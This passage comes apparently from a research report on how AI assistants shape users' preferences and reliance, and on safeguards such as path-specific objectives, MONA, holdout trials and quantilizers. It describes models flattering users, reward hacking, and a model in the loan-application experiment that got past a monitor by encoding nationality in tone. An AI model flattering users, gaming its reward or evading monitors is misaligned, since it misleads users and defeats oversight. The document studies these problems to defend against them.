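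Later election studies found small effects. In 2020, researchers paid some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to leave for six weeks, while a control group left for one week. Nieman Lab reports that those who left Facebook for longer may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which covers the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its results with earlier experiments and estimated that well-being improved by 0.05 standard deviations. Zengin, in *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, reports minimal effects from a similar experiment with 4,971 people during the 2024 US election.

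Spillover also limits what these experiments can measure. A person who leaves Facebook still has friends who use it and talk about what they saw there. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one person leaving, which may be quite different from the effect of a whole town leaving.

The closest evidence for AI comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. This group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than people who carried on as usual, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment included 12,365 people and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.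 A developer who looked only at ratings of the conversations would have missed these effects.

Random assignment matters here because lonely people may seek out chatbots. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but we can't tell from that alone which came first. The French experiment avoids this problem, although participants had the conversations because they were asked to, and many might never have started them on their own. Not everyone responds in the same way, and people who already eat most of their meals alone have fewer shared meals to lose. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

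Fewer shared dinners also affect people who never used the AI. If Ruth stays home, the friend who would have eaten with her may eat alone too. In the French experiment, few of these friends would have been in the control group, because the participants were a tiny fraction of the population. In a trial where most people had the assistant, many of the friends would be in the holdout group, and their extra evenings alone would make the assistant look less harmful.

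## Studies of reliance on AI assistants

Framing, timing and mood affect how Ruth responds to a particular message. Her reliance on the assistant builds up over many sessions and changes how strongly these and other influences affect her. Once she trusts the assistant's judgement over her own, a warm description, a late-night offer or a plain list of books may each sway her more than it did when she was a new user.

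Suppose that a suggestion moves a user's taste by 1 unit in the first week, and that growing reliance raises this effect by 10% a week. After eight weeks, the same suggestion moves it by 1.1⁸ = 2.14 units. A preference dynamics model fitted at the start still predicts 1 unit, so it misses 53% of the shift. If the penalty is the square of the predicted shift, it is 1 when it should be 4.6. Refitting the model every four weeks would reduce the largest miss to 32%, just before each update.

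The penalty also gives the assistant no reason to avoid making Ruth reliant. In this example, two months of friendly, useful advice doubles the effect of later suggestions, but the assistant incurs no penalty because the advice need not change her taste in books. Under some proposals for path-specific objectives, which reward a system only for effects produced through approved routes, growing user loyalty even counts as harmless.

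The 10% figure is invented, and the effect of suggestions can also shrink with repetition, as it did in the HeartSteps walking trial. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) gives a reason to expect growth, at least for emotional support. People often find an AI's support better than they expected, and it is always available, while friends are less predictable. Each good experience therefore makes another conversation with the AI more likely, as do companion apps that plead with users not to leave.

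Reliance is hard to measure, so studies use substitutes such as hours of use, emotional attachment or the intention to return. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' reports of their own behaviour didn't fit some common ideas of dependence, particularly those based on time spent. Someone who uses an assistant for six hours a day to fix code may rely on its judgement less than someone who asks it once a week whether to stay married.

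### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that people were handing over their judgement. The conversations came from eight days in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't match those values. A transcript seldom shows any of this directly, so they looked for conversations that could lead to disempowerment.

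| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe or moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms that a network of people is stalking the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user asks whether they are a good person and accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | The user sends romantic messages that the assistant wrote word for word |

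One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also rated four "amplifying factors": reliance, emotional attachment, treating the AI as an authority, and vulnerability. In the severe cases of reliance, people asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user lacked support from other people or had rejected it.

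Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. But moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

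These rates don't show how many people are affected. If everyone had one conversation a day, 0.076% could mean that each person has a severe conversation every three and a half years, or that one person in 1,300 has one every day. For a related problem, OpenAI has published a figure per person. It found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

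Conversations with stronger signs of reliance also had more disempowerment potential, and that potential more often seemed to have been realized. This fits the idea that reliance strengthens other kinds of influence. However, the same model made all of these ratings from the same transcript, and a person in crisis may both rely more on an assistant and be easier to mislead.

The ratings are approximate too. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always gave a rating of "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

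### Why transcripts show potential and not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness. The doctor's position creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on what the doctor does and what the patient wants. Similarly, if Ruth asks an assistant whether to leave her walking group, the transcript doesn't show how much she values the group, whether she left, or what she would have done without the advice.

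Some transcripts contain signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant wrote and regretting it at once. Some said, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant, and most of those who adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

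The researchers also examined each conversation in isolation. They could find people who already relied heavily on Claude, but not watch anyone's reliance grow.

The analysis of trends over time used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those subjects.

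The rise may still reflect a change in who rates conversations and why. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 60 are complaints about simple mistakes and 4 others have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 4 are now out of 70, and their share rises from 4% to 5.7%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

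### Approval of the affected conversations

In the rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when there was moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and was similar across subjects. It doesn't prove that users preferred the disempowering replies, since each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Some people may also sincerely want to hand over certain decisions.

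Users often rate a response before its consequences appear, which is a problem for a system trained on approval. Approval was well below average in transcripts where someone had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average where someone had adopted a false belief. If Ruth likes a message that an assistant wrote for her to send to a friend, training can reward the assistant straight away. If the message later ends the friendship, the rating changes only if she returns to change it. Training on approval can therefore actively reward influence whose harm appears only after the rating.

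The strength of that reward depends on how a developer uses the ratings. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Disempowering answers were about as common when it had more replies to pick from. The preference model therefore didn't strongly favour such answers, although the raw ratings might suggest it would, but it also did little to prevent them.

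OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o more directly on users' ratings, then withdrew the update because it flattered users. OpenAI believes that the added reward for good ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well in offline tests. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. The company went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model. But the trial results were based partly on the same kind of approval that had shaped the model in training, so a model that had become better at winning approval was likely to pass.

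OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it wouldn't protect Ruth, who is sincerely satisfied with her thrillers by the twelfth week. OpenAI's accounts don't measure whether the update made people more reliant, and a few days would have been a short time to find out. The episode shows that ratings can reward flattery while a company's tests miss it, but experiments are needed to show whether flattery increases reliance.

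### Randomised trials of flattery and repeated use

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

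After talking to the flattering version, people were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In another of the experiments, a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how people judged the conflict, so the AI's verdict seems to have mattered more than its tone.

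The "dependence" in the title refers to people's intention to return after a single conversation, which is quite different from letting an assistant's judgement replace one's own. The experiments also had no neutral version for comparison, so people may have wanted to return to the flattering version mainly because the other one had told them they were wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version of the AI and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal subjects with an AI every other day or had no assigned AI. One version of the AI agreed with the user, one argued back, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

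People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was weaker among users of the flattering AI than among users of the neutral AI, but the difference was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). Of all the measures in these trials, this one is closest to reliance as defined here, because it records whose judgement people would seek. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), but spent as much time with other people.

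The trial only partly supports the idea that reliance keeps growing. The shift toward seeking advice from the AI appeared early and persisted. People felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, especially by the flattering version, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. But their intention to act on its advice, the measure closest to the strength of a suggestion, didn't increase over time, though it was higher with the flattering AI from the start. In Ruth's case, a suggestion would then have a larger but fairly constant effect, which a preference dynamics model fitted after the first week or two could capture.

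Akbulut and colleagues also found that changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people came mainly from repeated use rather than from what the AI knew about them. In their five-day study of relationship advice, some people talked to a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, some to one with information from a survey, and some to one with neither. Deleting an assistant's memory might therefore do little to stop people from feeling closer to it over time. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

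In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, and heavier use was linked to worse outcomes, but these correlations don't establish causation.

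The trial compared different ways of using a chatbot, with no group that didn't use one, so this result is not evidence that chatbots are harmless. The trial appears to be the same 28-day study in which Shi, Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations shifted preferences toward AI. If so, people's choice of whom to talk to changed while their scores for emotional dependence did not, and a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change.

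None of these trials measured whether the same suggestion moves people further after months of use. An experiment could test this by having one half of the participants start using an assistant now and the other half eight weeks later. As soon as the second group started, a random half of each group would receive the same suggestion about a harmless subject. If the suggestion moved new users by 0.2 standard deviations and eight-week users by 2.14 times as much, the experiment would need about 600 people in each of the four resulting groups, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

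### Reasonable reliance and loss of judgement

Growing reliance may simply mean that people have learned that the advice is good. If Ruth enjoys 60% of the books she picks herself and 80% of those the assistant picks, she does better by taking the assistant's picks every time. Sharma and colleagues accept this point, and don't count it as disempowerment when a person defers to a doctor or loses the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

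Even a flattering assistant can improve people's thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the AI flattered them and favoured arguments for what they already thought. Most of the experts surveyed had expected it to push people further toward those leanings. Making the AI more flattering weakened this shift away from initial leanings. The shift was stronger among people who often used AI outside the experiment, though we would expect it to be weaker if frequent use made people seek only confirmation.

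Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, and the experiment didn't follow the same people over months. It found no preference for more flattery, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering AI over the neutral and challenging ones. The difference in topics may explain this, since people may want information when they make an economic decision and sympathy when they discuss a personal problem.

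Whether Ruth's reliance on the assistant is reasonable or a loss of judgement depends less on how often she follows it than on whether she would notice a reason to stop.

| Situation | Reasonable reliance | Loss of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The advice gets worse | She follows it less | She follows it as before |
| A friend disagrees with the assistant | She considers both opinions | She dismisses the friend because the assistant has spoken |
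| She loses a skill through disuse | She can still tell good advice from bad | She needed that skill to judge the advice |
| She learns how the assistant influenced her | She is content to continue | She wishes she had decided differently |

It is hard to tell the two apart from ordinary records. Suppose 5% of an assistant's suggestions are unsound. Two users each follow 90% of the sound suggestions, but the first follows 30% of the unsound ones and the second follows 85%. Their overall rates are almost the same, at 87% and 90%, although the second user has nearly stopped checking.

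A direct test would mix harmless bad suggestions with good ones and see which ones people accept. Akbulut and colleagues ended their study with such a task. Participants believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible new uses for a household item, and the AI suggested some impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it poorly.

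Even reasonable reliance strengthens the effect of each suggestion, so a model of preference dynamics would need it as an input too. Ruth's trust is based on the assistant's past advice, but a developer can change the assistant overnight. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users in two days, and many of them had formed their opinion of ChatGPT's advice while using earlier versions.

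## Safeguards and how far they cover unmodelled channels

Besides penalising the change its model predicts, Ruth's developer can remove the assistant's incentive to change her preferences, shorten the period over which the assistant plans, or give the preference dynamics model more inputs. It can also compare her with people in a holdout group, calculate how strong a hidden channel would have to be to matter, or limit what the assistant may do. These safeguards require different knowledge in advance, and they fail in different ways when the developer overlooks a channel. Much of the evidence for them comes from small simulations.

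### Removing the incentive

A path-specific objective rewards a system only for the effects its actions have through approved causal routes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first divides the world into delicate and robust parts. Something is delicate if designers can't easily specify its desired state and deliberate action can easily harm it, as might be true of a person's political beliefs. For Ruth's assistant, her taste in books could be delicate and her calendar robust.

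The designer then draws a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions through the state of the world to its reward. The system can have an incentive to control Ruth's taste only if arrows lead from an action to her taste and from there to the reward. The designer deletes every arrow that leads from the actions or the robust state into the delicate state. Finally, the designer gives the delicate state a "natural" value and calculates the reward as if Ruth's taste had that value. The value can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how tastes usually change, or from her initial taste.

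In the paper's toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent whose reward assumes that the person stays on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route. But if it makes random moves 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short route. Its reward averages 1.43.

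This method can cover a channel that nobody has identified. In the earlier worked example, the assistant's reward was 10(c + f) − c² − f², where c and f are the shifts in Ruth's taste caused by content and framing. The 10(c + f) term comes from her changed taste. Scoring the assistant as if her taste hadn't changed leaves only −c² − f², so the assistant does best by not shifting her taste through either channel. Penalizing content alone still left a framing shift of 5.

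The developer has to calculate this score in a simulation, because Ruth's actual ratings depend on her actual taste and would restore the incentive. It also has to list everything about her that needs protection. Suppose a warm description also cheers her up, adding 2 points per unit to her ratings, and the developer has classed her mood as robust. The score becomes 2f − c² − f², so the assistant sets f at 1. Her taste then shifts by 1, even though the shift adds nothing to the assistant's score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a path-specific test only classifies a channel, and that someone must separately establish whether the channel is available and profitable.

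### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender shows an article, and the user changes:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the article's topic

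new interest in that topic = old interest + 0.003, then rescaled

The rescaling keeps the user's interest vector at length 1, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. For a user with two interests, at 0.6 and 0.8, showing the first topic 500 times would raise interest in it to about 0.98.

Each recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the next click, and this training does not reward planning ahead. But an outer loop, called population-based training, regularly replaces the least accurate of 20 recommenders with copies of the most accurate. A recommender that happens to make its users more predictable is therefore more likely to be kept. Accuracy rose faster and users' interests drifted further with the outer loop than without it. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the loop caused extra drift only among those that were right more than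 60% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the user population at every step, so any benefit from changing its users goes to the next recommender. Swapping worked well in two much simpler tests but did not noticeably reduce drift in the recommender experiment. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies diverge, so good recommendations for one are wrong for another. When Farquhar and colleagues tried swapping, it slowed learning and drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

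The path-specific objective classes users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a service shouldn't try to change what people want but may earn their loyalty by serving them well. It changes only the score that decides which recommenders survive. All three ways of setting the natural value reduced drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

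Interests still drifted, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing people the same topics. Removing an incentive to change something about a person therefore protects them only if that thing is "stable", meaning that actions not meant to change it seldom harm it. In the paper's example, the articles that most interest someone also happen to be radicalising, so a system built only to show them interesting articles would radicalise them anyway.

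Loyalty drifted as much as before, as the researchers intended. The simulated recommender can raise loyalty only by showing people what they like, but a companion app can also plead with users not to leave. If a developer treats Ruth's reliance as a kind of loyalty, the assistant keeps its full incentive to increase that reliance.

Using initial preferences as the natural value can also reward an assistant for keeping someone in a life they dislike. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant scored by his initial ambition does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however unhappy he becomes.

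### Why experiments can't measure these effects

Once effects extend beyond a single step, no experiment can measure them along one path alone. Suppose the assistant suggests a thriller and Ruth reads it. This affects her next rating directly, because she now wants the sequel, and through her taste, because she has grown fonder of thrillers. The objective allows the first effect and excludes the second. To calculate the score, the developer needs to know how Ruth would rate the next suggestion if she had read the book but had the taste she would have had without reading it. An experiment can't produce that combination, because each person either reads the book or doesn't.

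In a simulation, the programmer can set the two separately. With real people, the developer has to add assumptions about how the effects are related, and Farquhar and colleagues say that milder assumptions may sometimes give bounds instead of an estimate. If the simulated Ruth doesn't resemble the real one, the calculated score may not exclude what it should. Apparently, no one has published a test of path-specific objectives on real people.

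### Shorter planning horizons

In the example at the start, changing Ruth's taste took four weeks and led to a higher total only from the seventh week. An assistant trained on the total over six weeks or less would therefore do better to leave her taste alone. The developer needs to know roughly how soon influence leads to a higher total, but not which channel it uses.

According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes longer to carry out and leaves some other influence too little time to make up for its initial losses. It also leaves later losses out of account, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons should therefore work best against spillover, effects outside the platform and growing reliance, which usually take time to benefit the system. They do little against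 a warm description or a late-night offer that works immediately.

An agent trained with a short horizon may also learn to act for later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. Agents trained to care only about the present step almost never learned to cooperate, but they often did when population-based training selected among many of them. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in small populations with very frequent selection. A company selects in a similar way when it repeatedly keeps whichever version of its assistant performs best in trials.

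A short horizon can also make a system less useful, because it no longer learns to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by adding an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward:

score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The system maximises this score one step at a time. It can learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

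One experiment on MONA involved framing. A language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on its own rewrite. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model read the rewrites and penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities and to base its decision on the tone, while incurring almost no penalty. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

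The penalty applied only to content, so the model could still use framing. A shorter horizon prevented this without anyone having to identify framing as a channel. But the penalty didn't cause the model to use framing. The researchers once reversed it by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. The reader that responded to the tone was also a language model, not a person.

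MONA doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded within one step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example and note that the system still has an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval. If Ruth herself approves each suggestion, the assistant is rewarded for describing it warmly. *Position* (2026) argues that training chatbots on people's preferences between single replies likewise favours agreement and validation.

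Newer results support this limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. In both cases, the model learned to exploit the reward, and some of the tricks were the same, such as asking several questions at once and phrasing questions as a choice between options. The second trick is a form of framing, and it earned reward even when the model was trained on single replies.

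Good approval may also be hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval with a learned estimate in a small grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the best run with a learned estimate, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval in the original data. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original used about a million. The agent had barely learned the game, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

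### More inputs for the model

To record a missing input, the developer has to know about the channel beforehand.

Some inputs are easy to collect because the assistant's logs already contain its own wording and the time of each message. The others are more personal, especially for spillover, which would require records about Ruth's friends, who never agreed to share anything with the assistant's developer.

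The records must also contain enough variation. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from a warmer description takes about 800 people, and the developer can use the same people to test the hour of the message if it is randomised separately. Testing whether warm descriptions work better at night takes more people because the developer has to compare two differences. This takes about 3,100 people if the differences are 0.2 standard deviations apart and about 12,600 if they are 0.1 apart. With six channels, there are 15 pairs to test for this kind of interaction.

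Recording an input helps only if the model has learned which of its features matter. In the loan experiment, the monitor was given the full text of the rewritten application and still did not detect its tone. Similarly, in the PUPPET experiment, language models with access to whole conversations predicted belief change only modestly well.

A developer can also add penalties as it discovers exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method that discovered penalties for patterns such as stacked questions, and its results suggest that the method also works when training covers whole conversations with simulated users. Such a method may therefore help with framing, which leaves traces in the text. But it would find no timing exploits if the simulated users never got tired.

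### Comparing outcomes with a holdout group

If the developer measures what people want after months of use and compares the results with those of a holdout group, any channel that changes the measured outcome will affect the comparison, unless spillover has also changed the holdout group. The comparison also includes side effects, so it complements path-specific objectives, which remove only the incentives to change preferences.

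The French experiment on personal conversations with AI is good evidence that a randomised comparison can find harm that users' ratings would miss.

The main weakness is delay. Suppose the assistant leads 5% of its users to give up an activity like Ruth's walking group, and their wish to stay at home then rises by up to 6 points, as fast as hers did. If this wish has a standard deviation of 2 points across people, a comparison needs far more people early on than it does later.

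| Weeks after the advice | Average change across all users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 points | About 70,000 |
| 10 | 0.20 points | About 1,600 |
| 26 | 0.28 points | About 800 |

A small developer would need months to detect the change, and the people it is trying to protect would keep changing in the meantime. A large developer could detect it in the first week, but only if it had thought to ask about evenings at home.

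The other weakness is that a survey detects changes only in what it asks about, so a survey about books would not detect a change in how Ruth spends her weekends. Asking about more outcomes helps, but with 20 unrelated questions and the usual 5% threshold, a harmless assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a stricter threshold and nearly twice as many people.

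How the developer uses the results also matters. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on a frozen model's actual decisions after reading the rewritten application. The model in training learned to influence those decisions through tone, and the problem that MONA had solved came back. An outcome measure is therefore safer as a check on a finished system than as part of its reward. But if the developer keeps trying new versions until one passes, the check starts to act as a reward, and the developer ends up selecting for assistants that change whatever the survey leaves out.

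### Bounding the strength of a hidden channel

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Epidemiologists used it in the 1950s, when sceptics suggested that a hidden trait rather than smoking explained why smokers got more lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a trait could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

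A developer can test a finding of safety by working out how strong a hidden channel would have to be to overturn it. If the developer's model predicts that the assistant will shift people's preferences by 0.05 standard deviations, and the developer considers anything up to 0.2 acceptable, a hidden channel would have to add more than 0.15. Eight weeks of covert argument moved political attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a quarter of that margin, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. A hidden channel as strong as the open conversation would therefore overturn the finding, but one as weak as the covert argument would not. The developer can run this test without identifying the channel, but must still judge how strong an unknown one could be.

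The method is less reliable for AI systems than for smoking because a system can increase its use of a hidden channel. In the worked example, the assistant under a content-only penalty shifts Ruth's taste by 2.5 through content. Suppose the acceptable limit is 4, and no past assistant has used more than 1 unit of framing. Based on past assistants, the largest total shift seems to be 3.5, which is within the limit. But an assistant trained on real ratings would use 5 units of framing, for a total of 7.5. The bound holds only if something stops the assistant from using a hidden channel more than past assistants did.

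Small channels can also add up. If five hidden channels each contribute 0.4, counting only one of them gives a total of 2.9, well below the limit of 4, but counting all five gives 4.5.

### Limits on actions and optimisation

The developer can allow the assistant to do less. The assistant might choose the books but have to use publishers' descriptions and send all suggestions at nine in the morning. If the assistant may do only what is on a list, a channel the developer has overlooked is often closed by default. For example, the assistant can't telephone Ruth's friends unless someone has allowed it to.

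A less drastic option is to have another model rewrite the assistant's messages plainly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions paraphrasing for a different purpose, to stop an AI system from coordinating with the model that judges it. Paraphrasing the messages Ruth receives would weaken slanted wording but not a slanted choice of facts. All such limits also remove welcome influence. They do little about permitted advice with large effects, since a plain sentence at nine in the morning can still persuade her to leave the walking group.

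Another approach is to limit how hard the system optimises. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, which MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent. If it uses the top 10%, it chooses any given action at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

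Suppose the base distribution consists of recommendations written by human booksellers, which do an average of 0.1 units of harm each through all channels combined. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% then does at most 1 unit of harm per recommendation on average, including harm through channels nobody has identified. If booksellers never use more than 1 unit of framing, the quantilizer can't either, whereas a maximiser would use 5. Quantilization works well with sensitivity analysis, which requires a cap of this kind.

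The bound depends on the booksellers being fairly harmless. It is also weaker if some recommendations do hidden good, because these can offset very harmful ones in the average. And it is little help over long sequences. Suppose that a tenth of the booksellers' recommendations push thrillers warmly, and that these score highest. Seven of them would come up in a row by chance once in ten million weeks, but the quantilizer would send seven in a row every week. If it takes a week of constant pushing to change Ruth's taste, a bound of a factor of ten per message gives her almost no protection. MIRI likewise warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

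Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple games. In each game, an agent that maximised a flawed score did well by that score and badly by the true one. In Hopper, for example, the flawed score rewarded leaning forward, and the agent fell over instead of moving along. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on the true score in all three games. Plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the three, although the abstract says that quantilizers outperform "baselines". In Hopper, however, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of attempts did much better than plain imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a different game, pinball. No later test with AI assistants appears to have been published.

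Some newer theory supports the general case for limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. However, a developer would have to find that amount, and the paper concerns disasters far larger than a change in someone's reading.

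Developers often limit optimisation by keeping a new system's behaviour close to that of an older one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that this distance alone can't show which methods are most vulnerable to errors in a score, because vulnerability also depends on where the errors lie. For example, a small change in a trusted assistant's tone could affect Ruth more than a completely new list of books.

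### The safeguards compared

In the table, T marks entries based on an experiment and I marks inferences. For holdout comparisons, T means that a randomised trial has detected a change through something like that channel. "Yes" in those entries applies only to measured outcomes. The T for path-specific objectives refers to loyalty in the recommender simulation, and loyalty is only a rough proxy for reliance.

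| Safeguard | Framing | Timing | Emotional state | Spillover | Effects outside the platform | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive to change taste (I) | Removes the incentive to change taste (I) | Only if mood is delicate (I) | Only if friends' tastes are delicate (I) | Only if her daily life is delicate (I) | Not if reliance is robust (T) |
| Short horizon | Slow gains only (T) | Slow gains only (I) | Slow gains only (I) | Mostly (I) | Mostly (I) | Mostly, without an outer loop (I) |
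| More inputs | Partly (T) | Mostly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly, using friends' data (I) | Partly, using data on her life (I) | Partly (I) |
| Holdout comparison | Yes (T) | Yes (I) | Yes (T) | Only with whole communities (I) | Yes, but late (T) | Yes, but late (T) |
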